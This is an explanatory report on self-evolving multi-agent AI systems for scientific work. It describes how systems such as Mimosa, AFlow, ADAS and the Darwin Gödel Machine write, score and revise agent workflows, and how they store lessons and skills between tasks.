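# Self-evolving multi-agent systems for scientific discovery: how they build workflows and how far benchmarks show them to be reliable

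## What does it mean for a team of agents to evolve its own scientific workflow?

A self-evolving multi-agent system is software in which several language-model agents divide a task among themselves, and which revises that division when the results are poor. In science the task might be to analyse brain recordings, train a model that predicts toxicity, or look for a compound that binds to a disease protein. Conventional research software follows steps that a person wrote in advance, whereas a self-evolving system writes the steps itself, runs them, receives a score for the outcome and rewrites part of the plan before the next run. Most of the work so far concerns computational tasks, where a failed run wastes little more than computing time.

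### A drug-design study as a workflow

*Mimosa Framework* (Legrand, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) motivates its system, Mimosa, with a computational drug-design study. Such a study usually begins with virtual screening, in which a program cuts a large library of compounds down to a shortlist. Next, molecular docking software fits each shortlisted compound into a pocket on the target protein and scores the fit. Molecular dynamics then simulates how the atoms of the protein and compound move, to see whether the compound stays where docking put it.

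A language model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent when software runs it in a loop. The model writes an action, the software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes the next action, until it signals that the task is finished. An action that runs something outside the model, such as a docking program or a database query, is a tool call. Some agents make tool calls by filling in preset fields. Mimosa's agents instead write short Python programs, so a single action can clean the input files, run the docking program over a grid of settings and discard the poor fits. The execution trace is the record of everything the agents wrote, ran and received.

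In a multi-agent system, one agent might do the screening, another the docking, and a third the simulation, while a fourth checks the others' output. The workflow defines which agent does each subtask, which instructions and tools it uses, and which agents receive its output. Legrand and colleagues write the workflow as a graph, *W* = (*A*, *E*), where *A* is the set of agents and *E* is the set of arrows along which results travel.

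If the simulation shows the best-docked compounds drifting out of the pocket, the mistake was probably made at an earlier step. The docking agent may have used a single rigid structure for a protein that flexes, or the screening agent may have discarded larger molecules that would have stayed bound. Late results often contradict early assumptions in this kind of work, as Legrand and colleagues point out, and a fixed arrangement of agents handles that badly.

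Part of the trouble is that a single agent doing the whole study ends up rereading all of it, because each step adds the model's output and the tool's reply to the input for the next step. Legrand and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models used information from the middle of a long input less reliably than information near the ends, and in which long-running agents gradually drifted from their original goal, a problem they call semantic drift. In theory, splitting the study among several agents helps. If each of *k* subtasks needs about *L* words of context, a single agent finishes with about *k* × *L*, while each member of a team handles about *L*. The drawback is that the simulation agent knows only what the docking agent passed on, though Mimosa reduces this problem by letting agents see a window of recent outputs. Legrand and colleagues also acknowledge research in which coordination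 between agents made sequential reasoning worse, so a team is not necessarily better.

Tools cause a different kind of failure, such as when a server goes down, a software library changes, or a better program appears that nobody connected to the system. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol in 2024 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*) as a standard way for agents to find and call tools. On request, a program lists the tools it offers, with the inputs and outputs of each, and the agent calls the one it needs. This makes it easier to swap one docking program for another, but it doesn't fix a study plan that calls for docking at the wrong moment.

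Plans are also rigid for historical reasons. Researchers have used workflow software to run large computations for decades, and the user normally has to define the whole graph of steps before anything runs. Shin, Souza and colleagues (2025) describe this constraint in *The (R)evolution of Scientific Workflows in the Agentic AI Era*. The user can add branches ("if the compound drifts, dock again with a flexible protein"), but someone has to foresee each case, and the conditions multiply. Shin and colleagues therefore rank workflows by how much of their own logic they can change, from static ones, through ones with preset branches, to ones that can redefine their own steps and goals. It is tractable to check in advance what a static workflow will do, but they describe the same problem as undecidable for a workflow that rewrites itself, meaning that no general procedure can solve it.

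Mimosa formally defines its workflow as a graph with no cycles, so within one pass a finding from the simulation cannot go back to the docking agent. Instead, the system changes the graph, or an instruction in it, and runs the study again. Such a team "evolves" its workflow by revising it between runs, based on evidence from the last one.

### What a system can change about itself

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, sort the changeable parts of an agent system into four: the language model's weights (the numbers that training sets), its memory, its tools and its workflow. Written together as θ, these parts change by a general rule,

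θ′ = *f*(θ, τ, *r*),

where τ is the execution trace, *r* is the feedback and θ′ is the system after the update. The feedback may come from outside, as when a test program fails, or from the system's own criticism of its work. A single update can touch one part or several.

The system in the drug study could change in each of these ways. After the compounds drift away, it could retrain its model on the traces of failed and successful runs. It could instead store a note that this protein's pocket opens and closes. It could write a script that extracts several snapshots of the protein and save it as a tool for later studies. Or it could add an agent that picks the snapshots before docking. Shao and colleagues examine existing systems of each kind. In Absolute-Zero, one model sets itself coding problems, solves them, and trains on the results. SE-Agent stores strategies drawn from past attempts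 in memory. Alita saves the tools it makes for reuse, and AFlow searches through possible workflows written as code.

The rule alone excludes almost nothing, since *f* could be anything from a full retraining to one edited sentence. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses the same form but proposes three conditions for an update to count as self-evolution. The change must come from the system's own experience, it must have a lasting effect on how the system acts, and the system must have some means of exploring or learning on its own initiative. The survey also defines success as total performance across a sequence of tasks. A system that refines a workflow for one study and starts the next from scratch has improved an answer, but arguably hasn't learned much.

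Few systems fully meet the conditions. Gao and colleagues call complete autonomy an aspiration and include weaker forms under the label "proto-evolution". Fang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Self-Evolving AI Agents*, likewise find that most agent systems keep a hand-made configuration after deployment, and that current systems remain far from safe, open-ended self-evolution. Legrand and colleagues describe their own system's search as a bounded refinement loop that stops after a preset number of rounds. "Evolution" is now the usual term for such a process, although it overstates what the process does.

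The following chapters deal mainly with the workflow, then with memory and tools, and only briefly with weights. A workflow can change while the underlying model stays frozen, so researchers can build such a system on a commercial model they cannot retrain. The boundaries between these parts are a matter of convention. Gao and colleagues group an agent's instructions with its memory under "context", while Legrand and colleagues treat rewriting an instruction as a change to the workflow, as this report does.

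### Evolving a solution, evolving the procedure, automating a laboratory

AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, often comes up in discussions of self-evolution, but it mostly does something different from Mimosa. It improves a population of computer programs, each a candidate answer to one problem. Language models write altered versions of the better programs, and an evaluator runs and scores each version. The results go into a database that determines which programs the models see next, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025).

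Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, illustrate the idea with the problem of connecting 50 points with as many links as possible without forming a triangle or a closed loop of four links. The traditional approach starts from a random network and adds or removes links as long as the score rises. AlphaEvolve instead varies the program that generates the network, on the reasoning that elegant solutions tend to have short descriptions in code. The evaluator is a deterministic program, typically supplied by the user, which here would count links and subtract a penalty for forbidden shapes. Across 67 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known answer in most cases and improved on it in several.

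When Georgiev and colleagues wanted only a good construction and did not care how readable the code was, they had AlphaEvolve evolve programs that *search* for the best construction they can find within a fixed time (for example, 100 seconds). AlphaEvolve can therefore evolve methods for solving the user's problem, but it does not change the outer procedure its designers set, by which it selects old programs and requests new ones.

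*EvoX* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) addresses that outer layer. EvoX runs one search strategy for a set number of attempts and measures how much the best score has risen. If the gain falls below a threshold, a language model writes a new strategy based on the record of earlier strategies and the current state of the population, and the search continues without discarding any solutions. In the team's own tests on 172 competitive-programming problems, EvoX reached a median score of 75.5, against 56.2 for the best open rival system given the same 100 rounds. On a circle-packing problem where AlphaEvolve had scored 2.635, EvoX scored 2.636. Changing the strategy evidently helps much more on some problems than on others, and all of these problems have a computable score.

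Even EvoX has a fixed layer, since people chose the length of the window, the threshold and the formula that rates a strategy. In Mimosa, people likewise chose the criteria for a good run and the rule for accepting a change. I know of no way to avoid this, because a system needs some standard for what counts as better. A fair number of the problems in later chapters start with these fixed choices.

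Automating a laboratory is different from evolving a workflow. In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses an experiment, instruments carry it out, and the results guide the next choice. Shin and colleagues give the example of Ada, which optimises thin films. Such a laboratory can run for months without changing its workflow, using one fixed rule to choose each sample. Mimosa can rewrite its workflow without using any laboratory instruments. In the drug study, evolving a solution would mean improving the molecule under an unchanging pipeline, evolving the workflow would mean changing the pipeline that proposes molecules, and automating the laboratory would mean having robots make the molecule and measure whether it binds.

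### Judge, benchmark and success rate

AlphaEvolve's evaluator can count links in a network, but no comparable program exists for most of the drug study because nobody knows beforehand which compound will bind. Systems that evolve scientific workflows therefore often rely on a judge, a second language model that reads the execution trace and scores it. Mimosa's judge rates, among other things, whether the run kept to its goal and whether the answer looks plausible. Without the true answer to compare against, it can give a high score to a result that is plausible but wrong, a risk that Legrand and colleagues accept as inherent in the method.

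A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks whose correct outputs are defined in advance, and usually a program checks the results. Legrand and colleagues use ScienceAgentBench, which has 102 tasks drawn from 44 published papers in bioinformatics, computational chemistry, geographic information science, and psychology and cognitive neuroscience. Each task is a single piece of computational work, such as preparing data or training a model, not a complete research project.

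Mimosa's success rate, the share of tasks whose output passes the benchmark's check, was 43.1 per cent (about 44 of the 102 tasks) with DeepSeek-V3.2 running the agents. The judge's scores steer the revisions while the system works but don't count towards this rate. The benchmark's own programs test the output separately, so a workflow can score well with the judge and still fail the task.

### Where the idea came from

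Machines that choose their own experiments predate language models. In 2009 Ross King and colleagues described Adam, a "Robot Scientist" that formed hypotheses about the genes of baker's yeast and tested them with laboratory robots. Adam reasoned with formal logic, within a procedure its builders designed.

Language models came into laboratory use in 2023 through two chemistry agents. ChemCrow connected GPT-4 to 18 chemistry tools and used them to plan syntheses, and Coscientist researched, designed and carried out a chemical reaction. In *From AI for Science to Agentic Science*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) class both as "autonomous scientific partners", which they define as systems able to conduct the entire cycle of discovery, from new hypotheses to refined theories. That label seems generous for planning a synthesis or carrying out a reaction. The designers had also fixed each system's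 tools and arrangement in advance.

Searching for the arrangement itself took shape as a research area in 2024, when *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (2024) named the area and divided the problem into a search space (which designs are possible), a search algorithm (how to move among them) and an evaluation function (how to score one). Its method shows a model earlier designs and their scores, has it write a new agent design, tests that design on example tasks, adds the result to an archive and repeats. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) lists several successors, including AFlow and AgentSquare, which assembles agents from interchangeable modules.

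Researchers tested many of these methods on coding, mathematics and general reasoning, where tasks are short and answers are easy to check. Scientific work involves specialised software, awkward file formats and results that only make sense to someone in the field, so success on the earlier tests did not guarantee success in science. Self-evolving systems moved into science in 2025 and 2026. OriGene, which Wei and colleagues describe as a self-evolving system, looks for new drug targets, CASCADE builds up a store of reusable skills for chemistry and materials science, and Mimosa revises whole workflows. AlphaEvolve was also applied to science, though it still evolves solutions. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports, on the company's own figures, 30 per cent fewer variant-detection errors from a program that corrects DNA sequencing. Legrand and colleagues observe that accumulating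 skills, covering many sciences and rewriting one's own architecture still tend to be features of different systems, each with its own tests.

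## How does a system write a workflow and then improve it?

Mimosa writes a workflow as a short Python program, runs it, and revises it one change at a time, keeping a change only if its judge gives a higher score. Legrand and colleagues built the system in five layers: an optional planner that divides a large goal into tasks, a scanner that finds tools, the meta-orchestrator, the agents, and the judge. They tested it with the planner off, so their results cover only single computational tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 served as both meta-orchestrator and judge, and GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2 or Claude Haiku 4.5 ran the agents.

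### From a task to a first workflow

Mimosa begins a run by scanning a range of network ports for programs that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol. The meta-orchestrator receives the full list of tools and gives each agent a subset. Every tool runs in its own container (an isolated software environment), so tools that need different versions of a library don't interfere with each other. A laboratory can add a tool by starting another server, without editing Mimosa.

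In the published tests, Legrand and colleagues enabled only six of the fourteen tool servers. These six covered PDF, CSV and text files, image analysis, Python editing and shell commands. The team disabled the others, including web search and molecular structure recognition, to narrow the agents' options and make the results easier to reproduce. The agents could still install scientific libraries themselves.

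Mimosa next searches its archive for a similar past task. An embedding model turns each task description into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with related meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. Mimosa compares two descriptions by the cosine of the angle between their vectors,

sim(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|),

which equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Among the archived tasks with a similarity above 0.7, Mimosa picks the workflow with the highest score, even if another task is a closer match, and makes one change to adapt it. If no task passes the threshold, the meta-orchestrator writes a workflow from the task description alone. In the published tests no task ever passed, because the 102 benchmark tasks differed too much from one another. All of Mimosa's results therefore describe workflows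 written from scratch.

The result is the graph *W* = (*A*, *E*) of agents and arrows. Each agent in *A* is a triple,

*a*ᵢ = (*p*ᵢ, *o*ᵢ, *θ*ᵢ),

where *p*ᵢ is its instruction, *o*ᵢ its subset of the tools and *θ*ᵢ the fixed weights of its model. In the current software all the agents in a workflow share one executor model, so in practice they differ only in instructions and tools. Since *W* formally has no cycles (it is a directed acyclic graph), there is always an order in which each agent runs after the agents that supply its input.

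Legrand and colleagues publish the meta-orchestrator's prompt. Its rules include one job per agent, a shell for every agent, and a strict checking agent at the end. It also requires each agent to finish with one of four status words. SUCCESS starts the next agent, RETRY runs the same agent again, FALLBACK returns the work to an earlier agent because the input was missing or bad, and FAILURE ends the run. RETRY and FALLBACK create loops, so a workflow that follows this prompt need not be acyclic. In the drug study of the previous chapter, a simulation agent that received a corrupt file could send the work back to the docking agent within a single run, but only if the meta-orchestrator had already included that route. Adding a new route still requires revising the workflow.

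### What splitting a task gains and risks

The argument for a team starts from the way an agent rereads its own record. If every step adds about *c* words, the *n*th step reads about *cn* words, and the total over *n* steps is

*c*(1 + 2 + … + *n*) ≈ *cn*²/2.

If *k* agents instead split the steps equally, each starting with an empty record, each reads about *c*(*n*/*k*)²/2 words. The team reads about *cn*²/(2*k*) words in total, so four agents read roughly a quarter as much as one. This estimate excludes the outputs that agents pass along and any work they repeat. Legrand and colleagues are less concerned with how much agents read than with semantic drift, which shorter records should limit. They attribute the drift to a model's growing tendency to stay consistent with what it has already written.

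One of their logs shows how long a single record can get. At step 184 of a single-agent run, GPT-4o read about 50,000 tokens (word fragments) to write 54, and by then it had read 5.4 million. It was repeatedly recommending that someone contact platform support about access to the dataset. Legrand and colleagues attribute the failure to GPT-4o's trouble with the code format that the agent software requires, so the log shows how much a model may have to read when its record is long, but it doesn't prove that length caused the failure.

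Splitting the work among agents lets early mistakes carry through to later steps. Suppose the task says "compare the two patient groups" and the data contain three. The first agent picks two of them, and every later agent accepts the choice because it sees only the finished table, not the decision behind it. Legrand and colleagues point out that better individual agents cannot fix a workflow whose structure doesn't fit the task, which is why they search over whole workflows. Even with this search, an error in the task description can persist through every revision, because the meta-orchestrator, the agents and the judge all work from that description.

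### One change at a time

After each run the judge gives four marks between 0 and 1, and their average is the workflow's score, *J*(*W*). A later chapter takes up whether this score deserves trust. In principle Mimosa wants the workflow with the highest possible score, *W*\* = arg max *J*(*W*), but there are far too many possible workflows to try. It therefore uses local search, which only ever tests close relatives of the best workflow so far:

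1. Take the incumbent, *W*ₙ.
2. Give the meta-orchestrator the incumbent's code and the judge's comments. It proposes one mutation: rewriting an agent's instruction, adding or removing an agent, or redirecting a connection.
3. Run the mutated workflow, *W*′, and have the judge score it.
4. If *J*(*W*′) > *J*(*W*ₙ), make *W*′ the new incumbent. Otherwise keep *W*ₙ.

The loop ends when a score reaches 0.9 or after ten iterations. Each iteration makes only one change, so it is easier to tell what caused the score to rise or fall. The cause is still uncertain, because the loop runs each candidate only once and agents rarely do exactly the same thing twice. A mediocre workflow can therefore rank first because of a lucky run.

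Suppose a biologist wants to know which genes are more active in treated cells than in untreated ones. The first workflow has three agents: a loader that reads the files, an analyst that runs the statistics, and a reporter that writes up the result and draws a figure. The loader sends its output to both of the others. The file listing which samples were treated has a name ending in ".csv", which normally means that commas separate the columns, but this one uses tabs. The loader reads the whole file as a single column, the analyst finds no treatment labels, and the reporter writes a tidy document stating that no genes differ.

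| Run | Change tried | Goal alignment | Collaboration | Output quality | Plausibility | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.40 | First incumbent |
| 1 | Rewrite the analyst's instruction: guess missing labels from sample names | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.35 | Reject |
| 2 | Add a validation agent between loader and analyst | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | Accept |
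| 3 | Redirect one connection: the reporter gets its sample list from the validation agent instead of the loader | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.925 | Accept and stop |

In the first iteration, the analyst guesses several labels wrongly and the score falls, so Mimosa discards the change and returns to the original three agents. The second iteration adds a validation agent that counts the columns, finds only one, and rereads the file with tabs as the separator. The analyst now gets a correct table, but the reporter still receives its sample list directly from the loader, so the figure has the wrong labels. Redirecting that one connection fixes the figure, and the score passes 0.9. If the validation agent had plausibly but wrongly matched labels to samples, the judge might have given the same score.

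### Where the next attempt starts

Mimosa always builds its next candidate from the best one so far. Other systems differ from it mainly in this choice.

*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (ADAS) lets the model draw on an archive of everything it has tried. Its meta-agent, the counterpart of Mimosa's meta-orchestrator, writes each new agent as Python code. A framework of under 100 lines handles routine tasks such as calling a language model, so the meta-agent only has to write one function that takes a task and returns an answer. The archive starts with well-known hand-made designs, such as having a model reason step by step or criticise its own answer. The meta-agent reviews each new design twice for novelty before testing it, and gets up to five attempts to fix code that crashes. Every design then joins the archive, whatever its score.

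This approach is attractive because ideas can combine long after they first appear. On a set of visual puzzles, the best agent used a complex feedback step whose components had appeared separately in iterations 5, 11 and 12 of 25, without high scores at the time. The gains varied by subject. With GPT-3.5 running the agents, accuracy on mathematics rose to 53.4 per cent, against 39.0 for the best hand-made design. On graduate-level science questions it was 34.6 against 31.6, each with a margin of error of about 3 points, so the difference could be chance. The ADAS team suspects that GPT-3.5 lacked the knowledge for those questions, which rearranging the agents would not supply.

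Showing the model its whole history may even lead to worse agents. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* reran this kind of search in three versions. On new questions from four benchmarks, the resulting agents averaged 52.2 when the meta-agent saw every earlier design, 55.9 when it saw only the seven starting designs, and 55.2 when it saw only the seven best so far. The best starting design averaged 49.0. Selecting the best designs gave the highest scores on the examples used in the search, but that small lead disappeared on new ones. Each figure averages only three runs.

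AFlow organises the history as a tree. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AFlow*, adapt Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs, which explores many lines of play and spends most effort on the promising ones. In AFlow each point on the tree is a complete workflow in code, and each branch is a modification of it. To start a round, AFlow picks a workflow from a shortlist of the best ones plus the original blank template, with probability

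*P*(*i*) = *λ*/*n* + (1 − *λ*) · exp(*α*(*s*ᵢ − *s*ₘₐₓ)) / Σⱼ exp(*α*(*s*ⱼ − *s*ₘₐₓ)),

where *n* is the number of workflows on the shortlist, *s*ᵢ is the score of workflow *i* and *s*ₘₐₓ is the best score. The first term gives every workflow an equal chance, and the second favours high scores. AFlow sets *λ* to 0.2 and *α* to 0.4. Suppose three workflows score 90, 88 and 80 out of 100. AFlow would pick them with probabilities of about 61, 31 and 8 per cent, whereas Mimosa would pick the first every time.

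A language model then modifies the chosen workflow. It receives the earlier modifications of that workflow, whether each one helped, and logs of wrong answers, rather than the entire history. AFlow runs the new version five times on a set of validation questions, records the average score, and adds the outcome of the change to the parent workflow's record. The search lasts up to 20 rounds. To speed up the search, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues supply ready-made parts, such as one that generates several answers and takes a vote. On school mathematics problems, the search improved its workflow in rounds 2 and 3 by adding such parts and in rounds 8 and 10 by rewording instructions. Other changes lowered accuracy, such as adding a reviewer in round 5 that overwrote carefully derived answers without any reasoning of its own.

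The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) has no separate designer, because each coding agent in its population can edit its own source code. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical Gödel machine, which would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are infeasible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change instead. An agent chosen as a parent reads the logs of its own failures, proposes a new feature and programs it into a copy of itself. The copy is then tested on a coding benchmark. If it still runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive of agents, even if it scores lower than its parent.

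An agent's chance of becoming a parent rises with its score and falls with the number of working children it already has. A fairly good agent with no children may therefore be chosen before the best one, and every archived agent keeps some chance of being chosen. Over 80 iterations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the success rate on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs to fix, rose from 20 to 50 per cent. Versions without the archive or without self-modification did worse. The model's weights and the rule for choosing parents stayed fixed, and all of this evidence comes from programming. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) lists two successors. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by the productivity of an agent's whole line of descendants, and Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while working on a task.

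MaAS selects a workflow for each query instead of searching for one best workflow. According to Legrand and colleagues, it samples from an "agentic supernet", a single large structure that contains many possible workflows. An easy question could get a single model call, and a harder one a team with a checking step. Mimosa also produces a workflow for each task, but does so by trial and revision on that task. MaAS searches beforehand, so its choice for a new query depends on how well earlier queries prepared the supernet.

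Published comparisons don't settle which method is best. In AFlow's own tests on question answering, coding and mathematics, its workflows averaged 80.3 with GPT-4o-mini, against 72.8 for the model without a workflow and 67.2 for ADAS. Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2026), who include several of AFlow's designers, reran the methods with Gemini-3-Flash in *Harnessing Agentic Evolution*. On computer terminal tasks, AFlow and the Darwin Gödel Machine tied at 44.3, with ADAS at 38.6. On abstract puzzles, ADAS came first with 36.0, ahead of AFlow at 31.8 and the Darwin Gödel Machine at 29.8. The ranking seems to depend on the task and the model, and none of these tests involved a scientific workflow.

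### Cost, diversity and legibility

A search for a workflow has a fixed cost, which makes sense only if the result gets enough use. Let the search cost *C*₀, and let the agent it finds cost *c* per question and answer a share *a* correctly. A hand-made agent costs *c*′ per question and answers a share *a*′ correctly. The designed agent becomes cheaper per correct answer once the number of questions exceeds

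*n* = *C*₀ / (*ac*′/*a*′ − *c*).

If the designed agent's running cost per correct answer, *c*/*a*, is higher than the hand-made agent's, *c*′/*a*′, no number of questions will recover the cost of the search. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* measured these quantities for ADAS-style search and found a break-even point on two of the four benchmarks, at about 15,000 questions each, and none on the other two. The designed agents tended to be more elaborate than the hand-made ones and cost more to run.

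A researcher may need a particular analysis only once, which leaves no later uses over which to spread the cost of searching for a workflow. The search can still be worthwhile, because a correct answer to a research problem can be worth far more than the computing it took. Mimosa runs a new search for every task. Legrand and colleagues report that, with DeepSeek-V3.2 running the agents, this costs $1.70 per task, compared with $0.38 when the first workflow is used without revision. An AFlow search costs more at the start, but the resulting workflow can serve a whole class of problems. *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025) reports about $44 for a 20-round search with the recommended settings. The Darwin Gödel Machine is the most expensive of these systems. One run on SWE-bench takes about two weeks, even though its designers test weak agents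 on 10 tasks and only the strongest on 200.

AFlow and ADAS also need a supply of questions with known answers to score their candidates, which Mimosa's judge does without.

Diversity matters because different workflows can succeed on different problems. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* measured how many questions at least one of the designed agents could answer. Coverage was highest when the meta-agent ignored its earlier designs, while building on the best ones produced agents that succeeded and failed on much the same questions. Mimosa's search is the least diverse of the systems discussed here. It stores every workflow it has tried, but within a task it derives new ones only from the current best. The Darwin Gödel Machine and AFlow also build on weaker candidates, which uses up some of their runs. MaAS can keep many workflows in use at once.

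A scientist who has to defend a result also needs to be able to read the workflow. *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* argues that people can inspect and debug code, and that language models are already good at writing it. Code can also express loops and conditions that a plain graph cannot. But a model free to write any program can write a convoluted one. AFlow's named parts make a workflow easier to read, as does Mimosa's format, which lists the agents, their instructions and the routes between them. The newer *FlowScout* (2026) also uses a graph, with separate nodes for model calls and tool calls, and guides its search with records of past tasks.

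A reader can trace every modification in the Darwin Gödel Machine through its archive, but a long chain of small edits to a whole codebase is hard to follow. Its developers, Zhang, Hu and colleagues, warn that repeated self-modification could make the internal logic too complex to interpret. With MaAS, a reviewer can read the workflow used for one query but can't approve a single workflow in advance for all queries.

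### Why Mimosa's gains run out

Legrand and colleagues plot the average change in the judge's score from each iteration to the next, pooling the runs of three executor models. The average change is positive through the first eight iterations, then shrinks, and turns negative at the tenth. Scores fell more often than they rose from the eighth iteration to the ninth and from the ninth to the tenth.

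Mimosa accepts only improvements, so the incumbent's recorded score can't fall, and the negative value must come from the newly tried workflows. By the tenth iteration, the typical new attempt was worse than the one before it. Mimosa would have rejected such an attempt, so the run is wasted but the user keeps the better workflow.

Legrand and colleagues blame the single incumbent. A search that tests only one-step changes stops at a local optimum, a workflow that no single change improves, even if a much better one is two changes away. In the invented example, suppose the loader should save its table in a new format and the analyst should read that format. If Mimosa changes only one of them, the analyst can't open the file and the score drops. Both changes together would help, but the loop rejects whichever it tries first, so it never tests them together.

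The history of the Darwin Gödel Machine shows that keeping a lower-scoring agent can lead to a better one later. In the lineage of its best agent on SWE-bench, a child scored lower than its parent at iterations 4 and 56. Mimosa's rule would have discarded both children and so lost all their descendants. Legrand and colleagues compare Mimosa's plateau to the one that the Darwin Gödel Machine reaches without its archive. The comparison is loose because the version without an archive always builds on its latest agent, even a bad one, while Mimosa always returns to its best.

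Other explanations fit the curve too. Mimosa stops working on a task once the score reaches 0.9, so the tasks that last until the tenth iteration are those that were hard to improve from the start. Chance alone would also make new best scores rarer over time. If ten workflows were equally good and their scores differed only by luck, the tenth would beat the other nine one time in ten. The curve also pools three models, so it may not describe any of them. Separating these causes would take repeated runs and a curve for each model, both of which Legrand and colleagues leave to future work.

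Keeping more candidates is not guaranteed to help either. In 20-round searches run by Zhang, Gu and colleagues, ADAS, which keeps every design, reached its best score by round 7 on the terminal tasks and round 3 on the puzzles. The Darwin Gödel Machine needed 19 rounds on the terminal tasks but only 5 on the puzzles. A larger population also leaves fewer runs for each line of descent. Ten runs spread over five lines leave two for each, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine had 80 iterations in which to recover from setbacks. Legrand and colleagues nevertheless propose to maintain several populations of workflows in a future version of Mimosa.

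AEvo, a system by Zhang, Gu and colleagues, adds a second agent that watches the search and edits its rules when progress stalls. This agent can change how the search picks parents, what feedback the model receives, or how many attempts to allow before the next review. AEvo scored 53.8 on the terminal tasks and 47.0 on the puzzles, against 44.3 and 36.0 for the best fixed procedures, at about three times the cost per round. In one puzzle run, the second agent repaired a fault in how candidates read their feedback. When the search later stalled again, the agent discarded the stale feedback and sampled more varied attempts, which produced the strongest candidate of the run. Its next two revisions made the results worse.

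## What does a system keep from one scientific task to the next?

A self-evolving system can save four kinds of thing from a finished task: lessons written as text, skills, new tools and whole workflows. The language model usually stays frozen, so whatever the system has learned is in these files. There is little evidence so far on whether these files help with later tasks. The most informative test is in *EvoScientist* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). With stored lessons, the system's code ran successfully more often, but the improvement was very small at the stage where it programs a new method.

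### Lessons, skills, tools and workflows

The simplest thing to save from the drug-design study is a one-sentence lesson about the moving pocket: "Dock compounds against several snapshots of this protein." A language model can write such a lesson by summarising the execution trace. The system then compares the description of each new task with the stored lessons, often using the embedding vectors described in the previous chapter, and adds the closest matches to an agent's prompt. Removing an old lesson is harder than adding a new one, because the error in it must first be detected.

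A skill spells out a procedure in enough detail for an agent to follow or run it. The drug study's snapshot script could become a skill that also docks the compounds against each snapshot and merges the scores. In *AUTOSCI*, Qian, Xu and colleagues (2026) use the word more broadly, for a structured procedure that specifies its inputs, the background an agent should read, the steps, the checks and the output format. Their system, AutoSci, calls the skills for the current stage of the research and updates a skill by saving a revised version. CASCADE accumulates executable skills, and its developers published their own benchmark, SciSkillBench, alongside it, as Legrand and colleagues note.

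*STELLA* (2025) describes a biomedical system in which one agent looks for gaps in what the team can do and builds tools to fill them. These tools join the "Tool Ocean", a collection of programs, databases and interfaces that later tasks can use. The manager agent separately keeps a library of reasoning templates from successful work. A saved tool means an agent doesn't have to write the same code again, but a fault in it is harder to spot than a bad sentence in a prompt, because the agent can call the tool without reading its code and sees only the output.

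A saved workflow, such as one Mimosa would retrieve from its archive and adapt, also preserves how the agents are arranged. For example, while a text lesson might state that docking results need checking, a saved workflow already includes the agent that checks them and its connections to and from other agents.

### EvoScientist's two memories

EvoScientist divides research among three agents. A researcher agent proposes ideas, an engineer agent writes and runs the experiments, and an evolution manager then reads the record and writes lessons for the other two. The system stores lessons about ideas and lessons about experiments in separate memories. In the published tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro generated the ideas and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the code.

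The researcher starts from a goal, such as a proposal on speech recognition for languages with little data. It retrieves the two most similar entries from the ideas memory, searches the literature, and drafts and refines up to 21 ideas. The ideas then compete in a tournament of pairwise comparisons, which gives each an Elo rating, as in chess. The researcher turns the winner into a full proposal.

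The engineer retrieves the closest entry from the experiments memory and works through four stages. It builds a first implementation (at most 20 attempts), tunes its settings (at most 12), programs the proposed method (at most 12), and runs ablations (at most 18), which remove parts of the method to see what each contributes. When code fails, the engineer reads the error log and revises the code.

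Afterwards the evolution manager summarises the tournament's top three ideas as promising directions. It decides whether the chosen proposal failed and records what went wrong. It also uses the engineer's attempts to derive a data-processing strategy and a model-training strategy. Only the contents of the two memories change from one task to the next. The agents' roles, the search procedures and the instructions for writing lessons stay the same.

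The manager summarizes "promising" directions from the goal and the ideas, without the experimental results. Only the winning idea is tested, so at least two of the three ideas behind the summary have never been tested. The record of failures has a firmer basis. If the engineer finds no working code within its budget, a fixed rule marks the proposal as failed. If the experiments finish, a language model reads the report and judges whether the method failed, for example by doing worse than the baseline.

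To test the experiments memory, Lyu and colleagues measured how often the engineer's code ran and produced valid output. The average over the four stages rose from 34.39 to 44.56 per cent after the system learned from its experiments. At the third stage, where the engineer programs the newly proposed method, the rate rose only from 20.33 to 21.57 per cent. If the average weights the stages equally, the other three together rose from about 39 to 52 per cent. Stored strategies seem to help most with work that resembles earlier work, such as loading data and training a baseline, but they did little for the part that is new in each study. The proposed method may still be useless even when its code runs successfully.

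The test used 30 goals, all about AI, supplied by experienced AI researchers. Lyu and colleagues mention no separate set of tasks for filling the memory. If they used the same goals to fill the memory and to measure its effect, part of the gain would come from a second try at the same problem. Splitting the goals into two sets would not fully solve this. Two concern machine translation and three concern language models for code, so related goals could end up in different sets.

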